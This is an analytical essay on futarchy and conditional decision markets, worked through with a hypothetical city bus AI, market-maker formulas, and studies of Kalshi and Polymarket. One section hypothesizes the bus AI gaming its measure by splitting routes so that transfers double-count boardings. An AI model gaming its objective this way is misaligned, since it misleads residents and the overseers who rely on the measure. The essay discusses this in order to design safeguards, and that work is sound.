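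Hanson's design has two protections. First, official agencies must keep calculating every old definition for as long as anyone holds a contract based on it. Traders would then judge the new rule by the old form, on which a missing answer still counts as missing. With a contract like Merkle's, this could mean running superseded polls for decades. Second, the markets may not approve anything that substantially changes how welfare is defined or measured. Voters and their representatives make those decisions. Merkle suggests that some parts of the polling system may have to be unchangeable. But a mistake in those parts would then be permanent, so it seems safer to let people correct them by a route that traders do not control.

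### Is futarchy any safer than an AI with a fixed goal?

A measure can be a bad one even if traders have no control over it. *Futarchy and Unfriendly AI* compares futarchy with a badly designed AI because of this worry. Suppose a legislature that uses GDP as its measure considers a subsidy for parents who pay each other for childcare that each used to do at home. A trader who knows that the subsidy achieves nothing should still bet that it will raise GDP, and she will be more confident the better she understands how GDP is calculated. Well-informed traders correct bad forecasts of GDP, but they have no reason to correct its flaws as a measure.

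Defenders of futarchy reply that it works at human speed, which gives people time to notice problems. The city could slow its AI to the same pace by requiring two weeks of trading before any new route takes effect. But when a crash blocks the main road, the AI has to redirect buses immediately, using its own estimate of what will raise the ratings. It will make thousands of these choices for every one that traders examine.

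Another reply is that people can ignore ridiculous results, such as a law requiring everyone to take euphoric drugs. The childcare subsidy, however, would look like ordinary help for families, and anyone who opposed it would seem to be opposing growth. Overruling the markets also affects their prices, because traders start to consider what a decision reveals about the people who allowed it. It is disputed whether conditional prices can show what a decision causes. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* presents the difficulty as fundamental, while Hanson's *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* offers remedies.

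The most convincing reply is that a democracy can revise the measure. Since a legislature may act too slowly to prevent a serious mistake, Hanson adds a market that forecasts welfare as the law will define it a year from now. Suppose the bus AI's measure is boardings and it proposes splitting direct routes in two. The proposal looks excellent under today's definition because passengers who change buses are counted twice. But a trader who expects the council to start counting completed journeys instead can bet that the proposal will do badly under next year's definition. If the price in that market clearly forecasts a bad result, the proposal is rejected.

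This would stop a trick that everyone can recognise once someone points it out, but not one that the council fails to understand within the year or that pleases a majority of its members. Hanson accepts that it also favours representatives who know privately how the definition is likely to change. Even so, futarchy with this veto is clearly safer than an AI whose measure nobody can alter. A bus AI could be made safer in the same way if the city kept control of the measure and made the AI wait for the veto market before any change that would be hard to undo.

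### Who decides what the contract pays

When the market settles, someone has to produce a number that the traders will accept. Hanson proposes that several independent agencies collect the data and that the median be the official figure, so that corrupting one agency has little effect. If three agencies report average ratings of 0.57, 0.58 and 0.71, the median is 0.58, while the mean is 0.62. The city also needs someone to decide whether it really adopted the proposal. If the AI runs night buses only on Fridays, people who traded in the adoption market may want their money back. Hanson would treat each proposal like a contract, which can name the person who will interpret it.

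Merkle identifies the poll as the most likely point of attack, since anyone who controls the ratings can also control the prices. He suggests having traders bet on whether anyone has corrupted the annual vote, and lowering measured welfare if they think so. But that bet also has to be settled, so a trusted investigator must eventually determine whether the vote was corrupted.

A market cannot provide this answer by itself. Hanson's *Futarchy Futurism* mentions markets that typically forecast their own closing prices rather than the consequences of a choice. Suppose the December contract paid whatever it was trading at on the last day. If everyone expected it to close at 90 cents, a buyer at 90 cents would get her money back, and nobody could profit from knowing that the residents were miserable. The same would be true at 20 cents. If the contract instead pays the poll rating, a trader who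 expects a rating of 0.58 can sell at 90 cents and make 32 cents if she is right.

The yearly payments in Merkle's contract have a similar effect, but more slowly. Suppose ratings stay at 0.58 but the bond trades at 90 cents. The holder receives 2.9 cents after the poll, so she breaks even only if 95 percent of next year's bond is worth 87.1 cents, which requires a price of 91.7 cents. For holders to keep breaking even, the price would have to rise faster each year and, after six years, exceed $1, the most the bond can ever pay. Traders who can wait therefore know the price has to fall. Nothing similar limits the price of a share index or a token.

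The price can change every minute, but it is informative only because a slower judgement will eventually prove some traders wrong. In Merkle's suggestion for choosing a president, citizens rate the president a year after the term ends, and traders forecast that rating before the appointment. Alignment researchers have considered similar arrangements without markets. Evans's *Predicting Slow Judgments* describes an AI that takes whichever action would get the most approval from a person who had thought about it for five days, for example. That person could consider safety and long-term effects as well as progress on the task. Evans notes that predicting such judgements can require mathematics, scientific experiments and moral deliberation, and that there is little data to learn from. A market could pay people to help with the prediction, but someone would still have to spend five days thinking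 in at least some cases.

Slow judgement can also help choose the measure. Hanson credits Peter McCluskey with the idea of testing welfare formulas against the decisions of a jury. For the buses, the council might describe 1,000 pairs of possible years, such as one with shorter waits and one with quieter streets, and anyone could propose a formula for scoring the years. A jury would later pick the year it preferred in each of 20 randomly drawn pairs. Until then, the city would use the formula that traders expected to agree with the jury most often. Since nobody would know which pairs the jury would see, a formula would have to do well on all of them. It could still be badly wrong about anything the council left out of the descriptions.

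## Getting enough trading for the price to mean something

Even with a good measure and a trustworthy settlement, the December contract is little use if hardly anyone trades it. Suppose two residents trade at $0.62 in March and nobody trades again until June. If the city cancels a popular route in May, the price will still be $0.62. In a thin, or illiquid, market like this, a small order can also move the price a long way.

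Most prediction markets have little trading. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that the largest 1 percent of events accounted for 64 percent of trading. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, counted the trades in 210,608 markets on Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, and found a median of 47 over a market's lifetime.

### Why traders stay away

Suppose a resident offers to buy the December contract at 62 cents. A seller should ask why she wants it before accepting. If she has seen next year's timetable and he has not, he will probably lose money. She should be equally suspicious of anyone who accepts. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, cite a 1982 theorem by Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey that extends this reasoning to show that rational traders who start from the same beliefs will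 not trade with each other at all.

People trade in real markets partly for reasons other than profiting from better information. The café owner wants insurance against a bad year, and a football fan enjoys betting on his team. Economists call such people noise traders, and better-informed traders profit from their losses. Markets on bus ratings are unlikely to attract many noise traders. According to Asterisk (2026), roughly 90 percent of Kalshi's trading volume is on sports. In *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, Mahrous (2026) studied 802,863 markets on Polymarket, a blockchain-based exchange. Basic features of the contract explained 22 percent of the variation in (log) volume, and adding the topic raised this to 51 percent. Wording and settlement rules added only about 3 percentage points more, so better drafting probably won't attract much trading to a dull subject.

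Information also costs money. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) shows that this prevents prices from revealing everything informed traders know. Suppose a trader can learn next December's rating fairly accurately by spending $500 on a survey. If the price immediately revealed her findings, everyone else would get them for free and she could not recover the $500. Nobody would then pay for a survey, so the price could not reflect any survey results. In the paper's model, prices reveal part of what informed traders know, and those traders earn enough from the rest to cover their costs.

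### A program that always trades

The city can encourage trade by paying for it. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (2012) describes Hanson's proposal for a sponsor to subsidise an automated market maker, a program that is always willing to buy and sell. His version is the logarithmic market scoring rule. For the buses, it would sell one contract that pays the December rating *W* and another that pays 1 − *W*. If it has sold *q*₁ of the first and *q*₂ of the second, it calculates

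C = b ln(exp(*q*₁/b) + exp(*q*₂/b))

A trader pays the amount by which her purchase increases C. The price of one more *W* contract is therefore the rate at which C rises with *q*₁, which is

*p* = exp(*q*₁/b) / (exp(*q*₁/b) + exp(*q*₂/b))

Before any contracts are sold, the price is 0.50. Buying *W* contracts raises the price, and the larger b is, the more of them a trader must buy to raise it by a cent.

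The formula also limits what the city can lose. Taking logarithms of the two prices gives *q*₁ = C + b ln *p* and *q*₂ = C + b ln(1 − *p*). At settlement the city pays *W* on each contract of the first kind and 1 − *W* on each of the second, and it has already collected the increase in C. The C terms cancel, so if trading has moved the price from *p*₀ to *p*, the city's loss is

b[*W* ln(*p*/*p*₀) + (1 − *W*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*₀))]

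If the price opens at 0.50, neither logarithm can exceed ln 2, because *p* and 1 − *p* cannot exceed 1, so the loss cannot exceed b ln 2. With b = $10,000, the maximum is $6,931, which the city would lose only if every resident gave the same extreme rating and traders had foreseen it. If traders move the price to 0.58 and the rating is 0.58, the city loses about $129.

Traders gain whatever the city loses, so the same expression gives the profit of a single trader who moves the price from *p*₀ to *p* and waits for settlement. If she expects a rating of *m*, she maximizes her expected profit by trading until *p* = *m*, when the price matches her honest forecast. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) describes the market as a sequence of such forecasts, in which each trader earns the difference between her score and the previous trader's.

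Suppose someone now buys enough *W* contracts to move the price from 0.62 to 0.72. With b = $10,000, the number of contracts is

10,000 × [ln(0.72/0.28) − ln(0.62/0.38)] ≈ 4,549

and they cost 10,000 × ln(0.38/0.28), or about $3,054. If 0.62 was the right forecast, the buyer can expect to get back 4,549 × 0.62, or about $2,820. A ten-cent jump in the price, which could change the AI's plans, has cost the buyer only about $233 on average, whether the purchase was a mistake or a deliberate distortion. If 0.72 was right, the buyer can expect a profit of about $222.

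Since b multiplies every term, all these sums grow in proportion to it.

| | b = $10,000 | b = $100,000 | b = $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City's maximum loss from an opening price of 0.50 | $6,931 | $69,315 | $693,147 |
| Payment needed to move the price from 0.62 to 0.72 | $3,054 | $30,538 | $305,382 |
| Buyer's expected loss if 0.62 was right | $233 | $2,334 | $23,335 |
| Expected profit from correcting 0.61 to 0.64 | $19 | $191 | $1,911 |

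The last row shows that a small subsidy gives traders little reason to do research. With b = $10,000, a trader who discovers that night buses would bring the rating to 0.64, when the market price is 0.61, can expect to make only $19. In a conditional market with a one-in-three chance of adoption, she will probably just get her money back, so her expected profit falls to about $6. For a $2,000 study to pay for itself, b would have to be about $3.1 million, and the city would risk losing more than $2 million.

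A more sophisticated market maker can reduce the cost, but only by sacrificing something else. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* shows that, for a fixed maximum loss, no design offers more liquidity than another at every price. In *Comparing Prediction Market Structures, With an Application to Market Making*, Brahma, Das and Magdon-Ismail (2010) had people trade on a randomly moving point that they watched on a screen. A market maker that updated its own estimate from their trades kept prices steadier than Hanson's rule and had a lower expected loss at similar liquidity, but its losses had no guaranteed limit. They also found that market makers that adapt quickly to shocks are worse at settling in quiet periods. A bus market needs both abilities, because its price should respond at once to a strike but not to one resident's overreaction.

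### Does more trading make prices more accurate?

Recent data only weakly support the idea that more trading means better forecasts, at least in prediction markets that already have some trading. People who run these markets often assume that it does.

*Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) sorts 46,282 Kalshi contracts into fifths by volume and measures how the average profit from buying at the closing price rises with that price. If prices were unbiased, profit would not rise. In the least-traded fifth, it rose by 0.45 cents for every extra 10 cents of price. In the other four, from less to more trading, it rose by 0.39, 0.32, 0.36 and 0.32 cents. The estimates imply that a 10-cent contract was overpriced by about 2 cents in the least-traded fifth and 1.3 cents in the most-traded. At 60 cents, closer to where the bus contract trades, the error was about a quarter of a cent in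 both. But the paper excludes contracts with less than $1,000 of trading, and a bus market may have that little.

Two analyses of Polymarket differ on whether heavier trading goes with more accurate prices. *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026) analysed 679 markets with usable prices from among the 1,000 largest. It counted a market's price as informative if it was within 25 cents of the final payout a week before settlement. About 89 percent of the most heavily traded quarter passed, compared with 71 percent of the rest. This test favours easy questions, since a correct price of 50 cents on a coin toss fails it. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) used the Brier score, the average squared difference between price and outcome, where lower is better. Across 1,019 markets, the number of trades had no significant relation to the score, and markets with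 wider bid-ask spreads had better scores. The paper suggests that the higher cost of trading in these markets deters casual bettors and leaves specialists to set the price, which is plausible but would need a separate test. On Manifold, a site where people mostly bet play money, *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* found that the largest markets were no more accurate than smaller ones early on, and possibly less accurate.

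Studies of the 2024 US election disagree about whether markets with more trading were more accurate. Crane and Strumpf calculated Brier scores, where lower is better, for the national race. Kalshi and three other markets without tight betting limits scored 0.166 to 0.185, PredictIt, which limited each trader to $850 per contract, scored 0.219, and three forecasts based on polls scored 0.241 to 0.252. In 24 House races that together drew less than $250,000, however, Kalshi scored 0.241 and the polling site FiveThirtyEight scored 0.192. These results fit the idea that markets need money to work, but the House contracts opened only six days before the vote, and the national race was a single event. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) cites a study by Clinton and Huang of more than 2,500 markets that found the opposite ranking. PredictIt, which had the least trading, was the most accurate, while Kalshi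 was right in 78 percent of its markets and Polymarket in 67 percent. A Kalshi spokesman told DL News that the study "completely misunderstands prediction markets." The exchanges also listed different questions, so their percentages partly reflect how hard those questions were.

Volume is an unreliable measure. Beyoud (2025) reports an estimate by Columbia University researchers that an average of 25 percent of trading on Polymarket over three years was artificial, with users rapidly buying and selling the same contracts. Large bets don't reliably improve a price either. Le found that in Kalshi's political markets, trades of more than 100 contracts were priced further from the true frequencies than single-contract trades, though this result was not robust on Polymarket and was mostly absent for other subjects.

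Who trades seems to matter more than how many people trade. The Jerusalem Post describes a study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts in which roughly 3 percent of traders were responsible for most of the movement of prices towards the right answer. Crane and Strumpf found that Kalshi traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93 percent of election volume, and that their positions had no relation to the politics of their neighbourhoods. A city would therefore do better to attract a few people who will study its buses than a large crowd who won't. The market would still need enough liquidity to make that study worthwhile.

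### One market for every decision

Small decisions are particularly hard to fund, because a trader's reward falls with the square of the error she corrects. For a small error *d* at price *p*, her expected profit is about b*d*²/(2*p*(1 − *p*)). If b = $10,000, a trader who discovers that a night route would raise the city's average by 0.001 can expect to earn two cents. Paying her $100 would require a b of about $47 million.

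The narrow measures from the previous section are much easier to fund. If the contract covers only the 5,000 people who like the route, and their average rises from 0.62 to 0.72, the same discovery is worth about $222.

Decisions also interact, since a late bus to the station may be worthless unless the connecting bus runs too. Ten separate pairs of conditional markets would not capture this. Hanson's rule can cover every combination in a single market, with a maximum loss of b ln *n* for *n* outcomes. Ten yes-or-no choices and the two sides of the rating make 2,048 outcomes, so with b = $10,000 the city risks $76,246, slightly more than the $69,315 it would risk with ten separate pairs. But traders would then have 1,024 possible timetables to study, and because the city can adopt only one, research on any of the others would earn nothing.

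Knowing in advance which questions will attract traders would help. Mahrous built a model to predict which markets would reach $1,000 in volume. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.940 when tested on the same period it was trained on, but 0.577 when trained on past quarters and tested on later ones. A city that opened thousands of markets could not count on such a model to choose where to spend its subsidy.

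### AIs as traders

AI traders could make many of these markets affordable, because they don't need to find bus ratings entertaining and can do research cheaply. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen, a company that builds forecasting AIs, estimates that an AI can do in half an hour what would take a person a week. If an AI could replace the $2,000 study of night buses for $5, the $6 a trader could expect from the conditional market with b = $10,000 would just cover the cost.

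AI forecasters now seem good enough to be useful. On 5 September 2026, an AI for the first time won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament for people and machines. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Each Cup has only about fifty questions, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes, so luck may affect the order at the top.

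A larger comparison had a similar result. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AIs with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. It found no statistically significant difference between the best system, from Cassi AI, and the superforecasters (p = 0.41), though this doesn't show that the two are equal. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate to compare them with newer systems.

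Some AIs have made money too. Hindustan Times reports that the company FutureSearch gained 6 percent on a $100,000 Kalshi portfolio between June and September, and that a Preseen developer turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. The second return is among the best in Kalshi's history, so it is a poor guide to what a typical AI trader would earn.

The markets on night buses, however, need conditional forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs on conditional questions, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The institute's experts expected gradual improvement and were preparing a new test. Until its results are available, success in the Metaculus Cup is weak evidence that AIs can price the markets on night buses.

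Cheap research also doesn't solve the problem Grossman and Stiglitz identified. If fifty AIs can each find the same error for $5, the first to trade may take the whole profit and the other forty-nine lose their $5. Each will do the research only if it has a good enough chance of being first. Profits from careless human traders may shrink as well. Veniamin Veselovsky, a co-founder of Preseen, said in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that AI systems would soon dominate sites like Kalshi, and that it might then be too late for ordinary investors to profit. If those investors leave, the city's subsidy will have to cover more of what informed traders earn.

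Similar AIs may also make similar mistakes. Suppose each of *n* forecasters has a typical error of *s*, and *r* is the correlation between any two of their errors. The typical error of their average is then

*s* √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

If each forecaster has a typical error of 0.05, averaging the forecasts of a hundred independent forecasters would reduce the error to 0.005. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the average's error would be about 0.036, larger than the three-cent gap on which the city would base its decision, and adding more forecasters would hardly help. Tournament rankings do not measure this correlation. The AIs may rely on a few underlying models and read the same news, so some correlation seems likely. The best forecasting systems already combine models from different companies, which should help where the models' mistakes differ.

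Unlike a simple average, a market price can be corrected by one well-informed person if she has enough money. Suppose the AIs agree on 0.62, but a driver has heard passengers complain all spring and expects 0.52. With b = $10,000, she would have to put up about $1,759 to move the price that far, for an expected profit of about $207 in December. The AIs, finding nothing in their data to explain the fall, would buy until the price was back at 0.62. She could keep betting against them only until her savings ran out, and the bus AI would see a busy market with a steady price.

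## Using prices to choose between actions

Suppose the city solves these problems and the prices on night buses become accurate forecasts. The AI can then take the action whose conditional market has the highest price. Running the night buses is priced at $0.64 and not running them at $0.61, so the AI would run them. But this rule can still pick the action that leaves residents worse off.

### How accurate prices can favour a harmful action

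Imagine that night buses lower the December rating by 0.01 whatever else happens, because of the noise. The local economy matters far more. Without night buses, residents give an average rating of 0.70 in a good year and 0.50 in a bad one. With them, the averages are 0.69 and 0.49. The council controls the budget, and it finds money for night buses mostly in good years. The chance of a good year is therefore 75 percent if the council adopts the buses and 55 percent if it rejects them. The two contracts are worth

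adopted: 0.75 × 0.69 + 0.25 × 0.49 = 0.64

rejected: 0.55 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.61

Traders may pay these prices even if they all know that the buses do harm, because the adoption contract counts only if the buses run, and they run mostly in good years.

The city instead needs to compare the two options over the same mix of years. The chance of adoption is one third, so the overall chance of a good year is about 61.7 percent. At that chance, the average rating would be 0.613 with night buses and 0.623 without them. In statistical notation, the market estimates P(*A* | *B*), the chance of *A* given that we observe *B*, but the city needs P(*A* | do(*B*)), the chance of *A* if somebody makes *B* happen.

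Dynomight's blog post *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025) gives a medical example. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56 percent as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. They are also thinner and richer, and they smoke less. Randomised trials, which remove these differences, suggest that taking vitamin D reduces the risk of death only a little. A market on whether a random person will die in a given year should still give a much lower price if that person has high vitamin D levels.

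Prices can mislead about the effects of an action even when traders are well informed. In *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015), the blogger Anders_H imagines a market on whether North Korea will attack the United States with nuclear weapons after the 2016 election. Everyone knows that the world is in one of seven equally likely states. Hillary Clinton wins in three of them, one of which includes an attack, and Jeb Bush wins in four, one of which includes an attack. The market price of an attack is therefore 1/3 if Clinton wins and 1/4 if Bush wins, even though changing the winner would not change whether the attack happens in any of the seven states. The election result and the attack are correlated only because both depend on whether the North Korean leader loses power.

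One remedy is to have traders forecast the common cause separately. The city could open four markets on the rating, one for each combination of night buses or no night buses and a good or bad year, and a fifth on whether the year will be good. Combining the five prices would give the correct figures of 0.613 and 0.623. Anders_H thinks this approach is impractical, partly because people may disagree about which causes matter. Each additional yes-or-no cause also doubles the number of markets on the rating.

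### When the prices make the decision

In the bus example, the trouble comes from the council's decision, which reveals something about the year. Dynomight describes a similar problem at Tesla. Traders might think a new chief executive would do slightly better than Elon Musk, but they might also have heard a rumour that the chair of the board hates him. If she fired him, they would take the rumour more seriously and worry that she might damage the company to hurt him further. The share price conditional on his dismissal could then be lower than the price conditional on his staying, even though dismissing him would raise the share price.

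The city could take the decision away from the council by committing the AI to adopt whichever option has the higher price at noon on 1 May. Adoption would then no longer depend on the budget, so traders in both markets would use the same 61.7 percent chance of a good year. The price would be 0.613 with the buses and 0.623 without them, so the AI would correctly reject them. Anders_H reports that this was the only remedy a discussion group agreed would definitely work.

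Dynomight argues that choosing the action with the higher price does not always work, and uses two coins to show why. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B has a 59 percent chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41 percent chance of being one that always lands tails. Each coin has a market in contracts that pay $1 for heads. When trading closes, somebody flips the coin with the higher price and cancels the other market. Coin A is more likely to land heads given what traders know now, but they should pay more for coin B. If someone finds out before the close that coin B always lands heads, its price will stay high and the contract will pay $1. If someone finds out that it always lands tails, its price will collapse and traders will get a refund.

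Bolton Bailey, a user of the forecasting site Manifold, ran this as a real market in which the truth about coin B would come out 24 hours before the close. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, traders soon pushed coin B to 90 percent. That price would have done harm only if somebody had acted on it before the truth came out, because by the close everybody knew which kind of coin it was.

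Dynomight then proposed a harder version, which *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* analyses. Every day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes immediately and an equal chance that the truth about coin B comes out. Each is equally likely to happen first. If traders expect coin B to stay in the lead until then, its fair price *U* satisfies

½(0.59 − *U*) + ½ × 0.59 × (1 − *U*) = 0

which gives *U* ≈ 0.74. The first term covers an early close, when the holder gets an untested coin, and the second covers a revelation, when she either wins or gets a refund. Coin B keeps its lead even if it is clearly the worse choice. With only a 45 percent chance of always landing heads, it would still trade at about 62 cents, so an early close would make the AI flip it instead of the coin with a 60 percent chance.

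Hanson accepts that the prices are badly biased in both versions. He calls the problem decision selection bias and says he has discussed it since 1999. He thinks it arises only when traders set a price, new information then arrives, and the decision follows, so he advises avoiding that sequence. If the city does not know when it will want to decide, it can open new markets just before each possible date, with "wait" as a third option. In the coin example, traders would then price coin B at 59 cents for an immediate flip, and waiting for the truth would have its own price.

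The decision maker may also already have information that traders lack. *Decision Selection Bias*, by Hanson, gives an example in which speculators know only roughly what a company would be worth with and without its chief executive, while the board knows exactly. The speculators' best information favours dismissing him, but the conditional prices favour keeping him. Hanson built this example as a worst case and finds that prices rarely mislead under other assumptions. He recommends letting decision makers trade, so that prices reflect what they know, and reading prices over a short period announced in advance. He also recommends paying more for information just before that period, to encourage traders to reveal anything they are holding back.

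Dynomight and Hanson therefore agree on more than their titles suggest. Dynomight is right that a mechanical rule is not enough, because a contract can gain value from news that may arrive before the decision. But the bias does disappear, as Hanson says, if the decision follows the price immediately and nobody who influences the decision knows anything that traders don't. A bus AI would often fail the second condition because it has ticket records and traffic data that traders lack. If it uses this data to choose, traders can infer what the data contains from its choice. The city could publish the data before it reads the prices, or have the AI decide using only the prices.

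So8res, a commenter under Dynomight's post, offers a further defence of the rule. Suppose the AI will flip a coin if its contract closes above 50 cents, and a trader who thinks heads has a 40 percent chance accidentally bids the price up to 51 cents with five minutes left. Because she moved the price herself, she can't take it as a sign that somebody has good news about the coin, so she should sell. So8res concludes that nobody should push an action into first place unless they believe it belongs there. This argument is persuasive when no more news is due. But in the version with the random close, news about coin B may still arrive by itself, so a trader can sensibly put the coin in first place without knowing anything good about it.

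### When people can overrule the AI

People need to be able to overrule a bus AI, but if traders expect them to do so, the prices again become unreliable estimates of the buses' effect. Suppose the chance of a good year is 60 percent and the AI runs night buses unless the council stops it. The council never intervenes in a good year, but cuts the buses in half of all bad years to save money. The buses then run in every good year and half of the bad ones, so the chance of a good year when they run is 0.6/0.8, or 75 percent. The adoption contract is again worth 64 cents. The buses fail to run only in bad years, so the rejection contract is worth 50 cents. A service that lowers the rating by 0.01 now seems to raise it by 0.14.

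The city can keep the veto and avoid most of this bias by changing what triggers a refund. Each contract would depend on which option the AI chose, whatever the council did afterwards. If the AI chooses night buses, the expected rating is

0.6 × 0.69 + 0.2 × 0.49 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.612

and if it rejects them, the expected rating is 0.62. Night buses now look slightly harmful, as they should. Medical researchers do something similar when they compare patients by the treatment a trial assigned them, including patients who never took it. The correction works only if the AI's own choice follows mechanically from the prices. It also makes the effect look smaller than it is, here 0.008 instead of 0.01, and a council that used its veto often would leave traders with hardly any difference to forecast.

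### Bets that nobody ever tests

Refunds create another problem, even when the decision is mechanical and nobody has private information. Suppose night buses would bring the rating to 0.64, against 0.61 without them. The tenth resident on the street, who values his sleep at $30, wants to stop them. With a market maker at b = $10,000, he can push the adoption price from 0.64 to 0.60 by spending about $645 on contracts that pay 1 − *W*. The AI compares 0.60 with 0.61, rejects the buses and refunds his money.

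If the buses had run, the trader could have expected to lose about $34 on this bet. Because they never run, he loses only the use of his money for a while, and he can do the same to the next proposal. In an ordinary prediction market, someone who keeps betting on false forecasts gradually goes broke. Here his forecast is never tested because nobody takes the action, so he keeps his money and his reputation.

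Other traders have a reason to push the price back up, because anyone who buys the adoption contract at 60 cents can expect to gain if the buses run. Enough buyers would return the price to 64 cents. But if their money runs out before his does, the buses won't run, so they get refunds too and earn nothing for being right. The city could address this by trying an action whenever enough people will bet on it at sufficiently favourable odds, but this works only if honest traders have more money than anyone who wants to block the action.

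Alignment researchers have also discussed a fix modelled on EXP3, a machine learning algorithm for choosing repeatedly between options when the learner sees only the result of the option it picks. Investors would put money behind policies instead of forecasts, and the city would choose each policy with a probability proportional to the money behind it. Those who backed the chosen policy would lose money according to how far the result fell short of the best possible one, and their losses would go to the backers of the other policies.

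Suppose investors put $4,000 behind night buses and $6,000 behind the present timetable. The city then adopts the buses with 40 percent probability. If it does, and the result is rated 0.61, which is 0.39 short of a perfect 1, the buses' backers might lose 39 percent of their stake, or $1,560. The tenth resident can no longer block the buses without risking money, because he has to back a policy that the city may choose.

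The scheme is only a sketch, though. If both options would produce a rating of 0.61, this version would transfer an average of $780 from the timetable's backers to the buses' backers, simply because the timetable was more popular. Investing would also be risky even for someone who knew exactly what each policy would do, because her return would depend on a random draw. The scheme's supporters suggest running it alongside conditional markets, so that the investors' money determines the choice and the markets' forecasts reduce the role of luck.

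### Why honest prices need a lottery

A trader may mislead the AI even if she doesn't care which action it takes. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manager who will hire whichever of two developers, A or B, is more likely to finish a project on time. Trades on the developer who isn't hired are refunded. Market prices put the chance of finishing on time at 60 percent for A and 80 percent for B. An expert believes that B's figure is right but that A's should be 70 percent. If she corrects A's price, the manager still hires B, so her trades are refunded and she earns nothing. If she also pushes B's price below 70 percent, the manager hires A. She then gets paid for her correction, and her misleading trades on B are refunded.

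Othman and Sandholm's *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010) was the first formal analysis of this problem. According to Chen and colleagues, the paper showed that a single expert advising a decision maker can have good reason to name the best action honestly. But when there are several experts in a market and the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast, no standard scoring rule makes honest forecasting the best policy. This includes the rule behind Hanson's market maker.

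Chen and colleagues extended this result by proving that honest forecasts maximise an expert's expected payment only if every action has some chance of being taken. Suppose the AI will certainly reject night buses. Two traders who agree about everything except what the buses would do must then expect the same payment from any given set of forecasts. No formula can reward each of them for reporting her own belief, because no event will ever distinguish the two beliefs.

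Dynomight uses much the same argument to show that changing the payout formula cannot fix conditional markets. Two traders might agree about what night buses would do in cases where the price ends high, but disagree about cases where it ends low and everyone gets a refund. They will pay the same price for the contract even though they have different beliefs about the buses' average effect. The proof is sound with a small correction from a reader. A commenter objected that the city only needs to pick the better option, which doesn't require an accurate average for each. This is a fair point, but the coin example shows that the market can also rank the options incorrectly.

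If every action does have a chance, the solution is simple. Let *d* be the probability that the AI takes an action, and let *s* be the payment that an ordinary scoring rule would make for a forecast about it. The city pays *s*/*d* if it takes the action and nothing if it doesn't. The trader's expected payment for that forecast is

*d* × (*s*/*d*) = *s*

The probability cancels, so she gains nothing by changing which action the AI takes. In the hiring example, the expert would earn the same amount on average for her knowledge of A, however unlikely the manager was to hire him. The tenth resident would also lose $34 on average on his bet, because if the buses were unlikely to run, he would lose proportionately more if they did.

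Chen and colleagues assume that traders care only about their average winnings and consider one trade at a time. Someone who trades repeatedly may still mislead others early and profit from their mistakes later, as in an ordinary prediction market. Their result also doesn't cover traders who want a particular action for its own sake. If silence is worth more than $34 to the tenth resident, he may still pay to distort the price.

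### What the lottery costs

To get honest forecasts, the city sometimes takes an action that it expects to be worse, and it has to be ready to make very large payments when it does. The table shows both drawbacks for two actions whose expected ratings differ by 0.03, with b = $10,000 and both markets opening at 0.50.

| Chance of taking the worse action | Average loss in the rating | City's maximum loss to traders |
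|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.015 | $13,863 |
| 5% | 0.0015 | $138,629 |
| 1% | 0.0003 | $693,147 |
| 0.1% | 0.00003 | $6,931,472 |

The average payment to traders is the same in every row. Only the size of the rare payment changes, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest starting from a budget. To find the lowest probability it can afford for each action, the city divides the most it could owe at the final prices, before scaling, by its budget. If the rejection price has moved from 0.50 to 0.61, that amount is about $1,989, so with a budget of $100,000 the city must reject the buses at least 2 percent of the time and can adopt them the other 98 percent.

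People may not keep to such a plan. Chen and colleagues admit that a manager can't credibly commit to hiring the slower developer because of a random draw. A city could bind an AI more easily than it could bind a manager, by writing the lottery into the AI's program and making the draw in public. The council would then have to let the result stand, even when the draw cancelled a popular route.

In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson proposes randomly rejecting about 5 percent of the proposals that would otherwise pass, because he reasons that randomly leaving things as they are does less harm than randomly making changes nobody wanted. A reader pointed out that the contracts would have to depend on the decision being random, and the arithmetic supports this. If 35 percent of proposals would otherwise pass, the random rejections make up less than 3 percent of all rejections, too few to have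 much effect on the price of a contract that covers every rejection.

With the right contracts, however, Hanson's method exposes the harm in the original bus example. The city compares two markets, one on the rating if the proposal passes and the buses run, and the other on the rating if it passes and the draw rejects it. Both have the same 75 percent chance of a good year, because the draw has nothing to do with the economy. The prices are therefore 0.64 with night buses and

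0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.65

without them. The second market ends in refunds at least 95 percent of the time, so the city would need to raise the stakes to make it worth anyone's attention.

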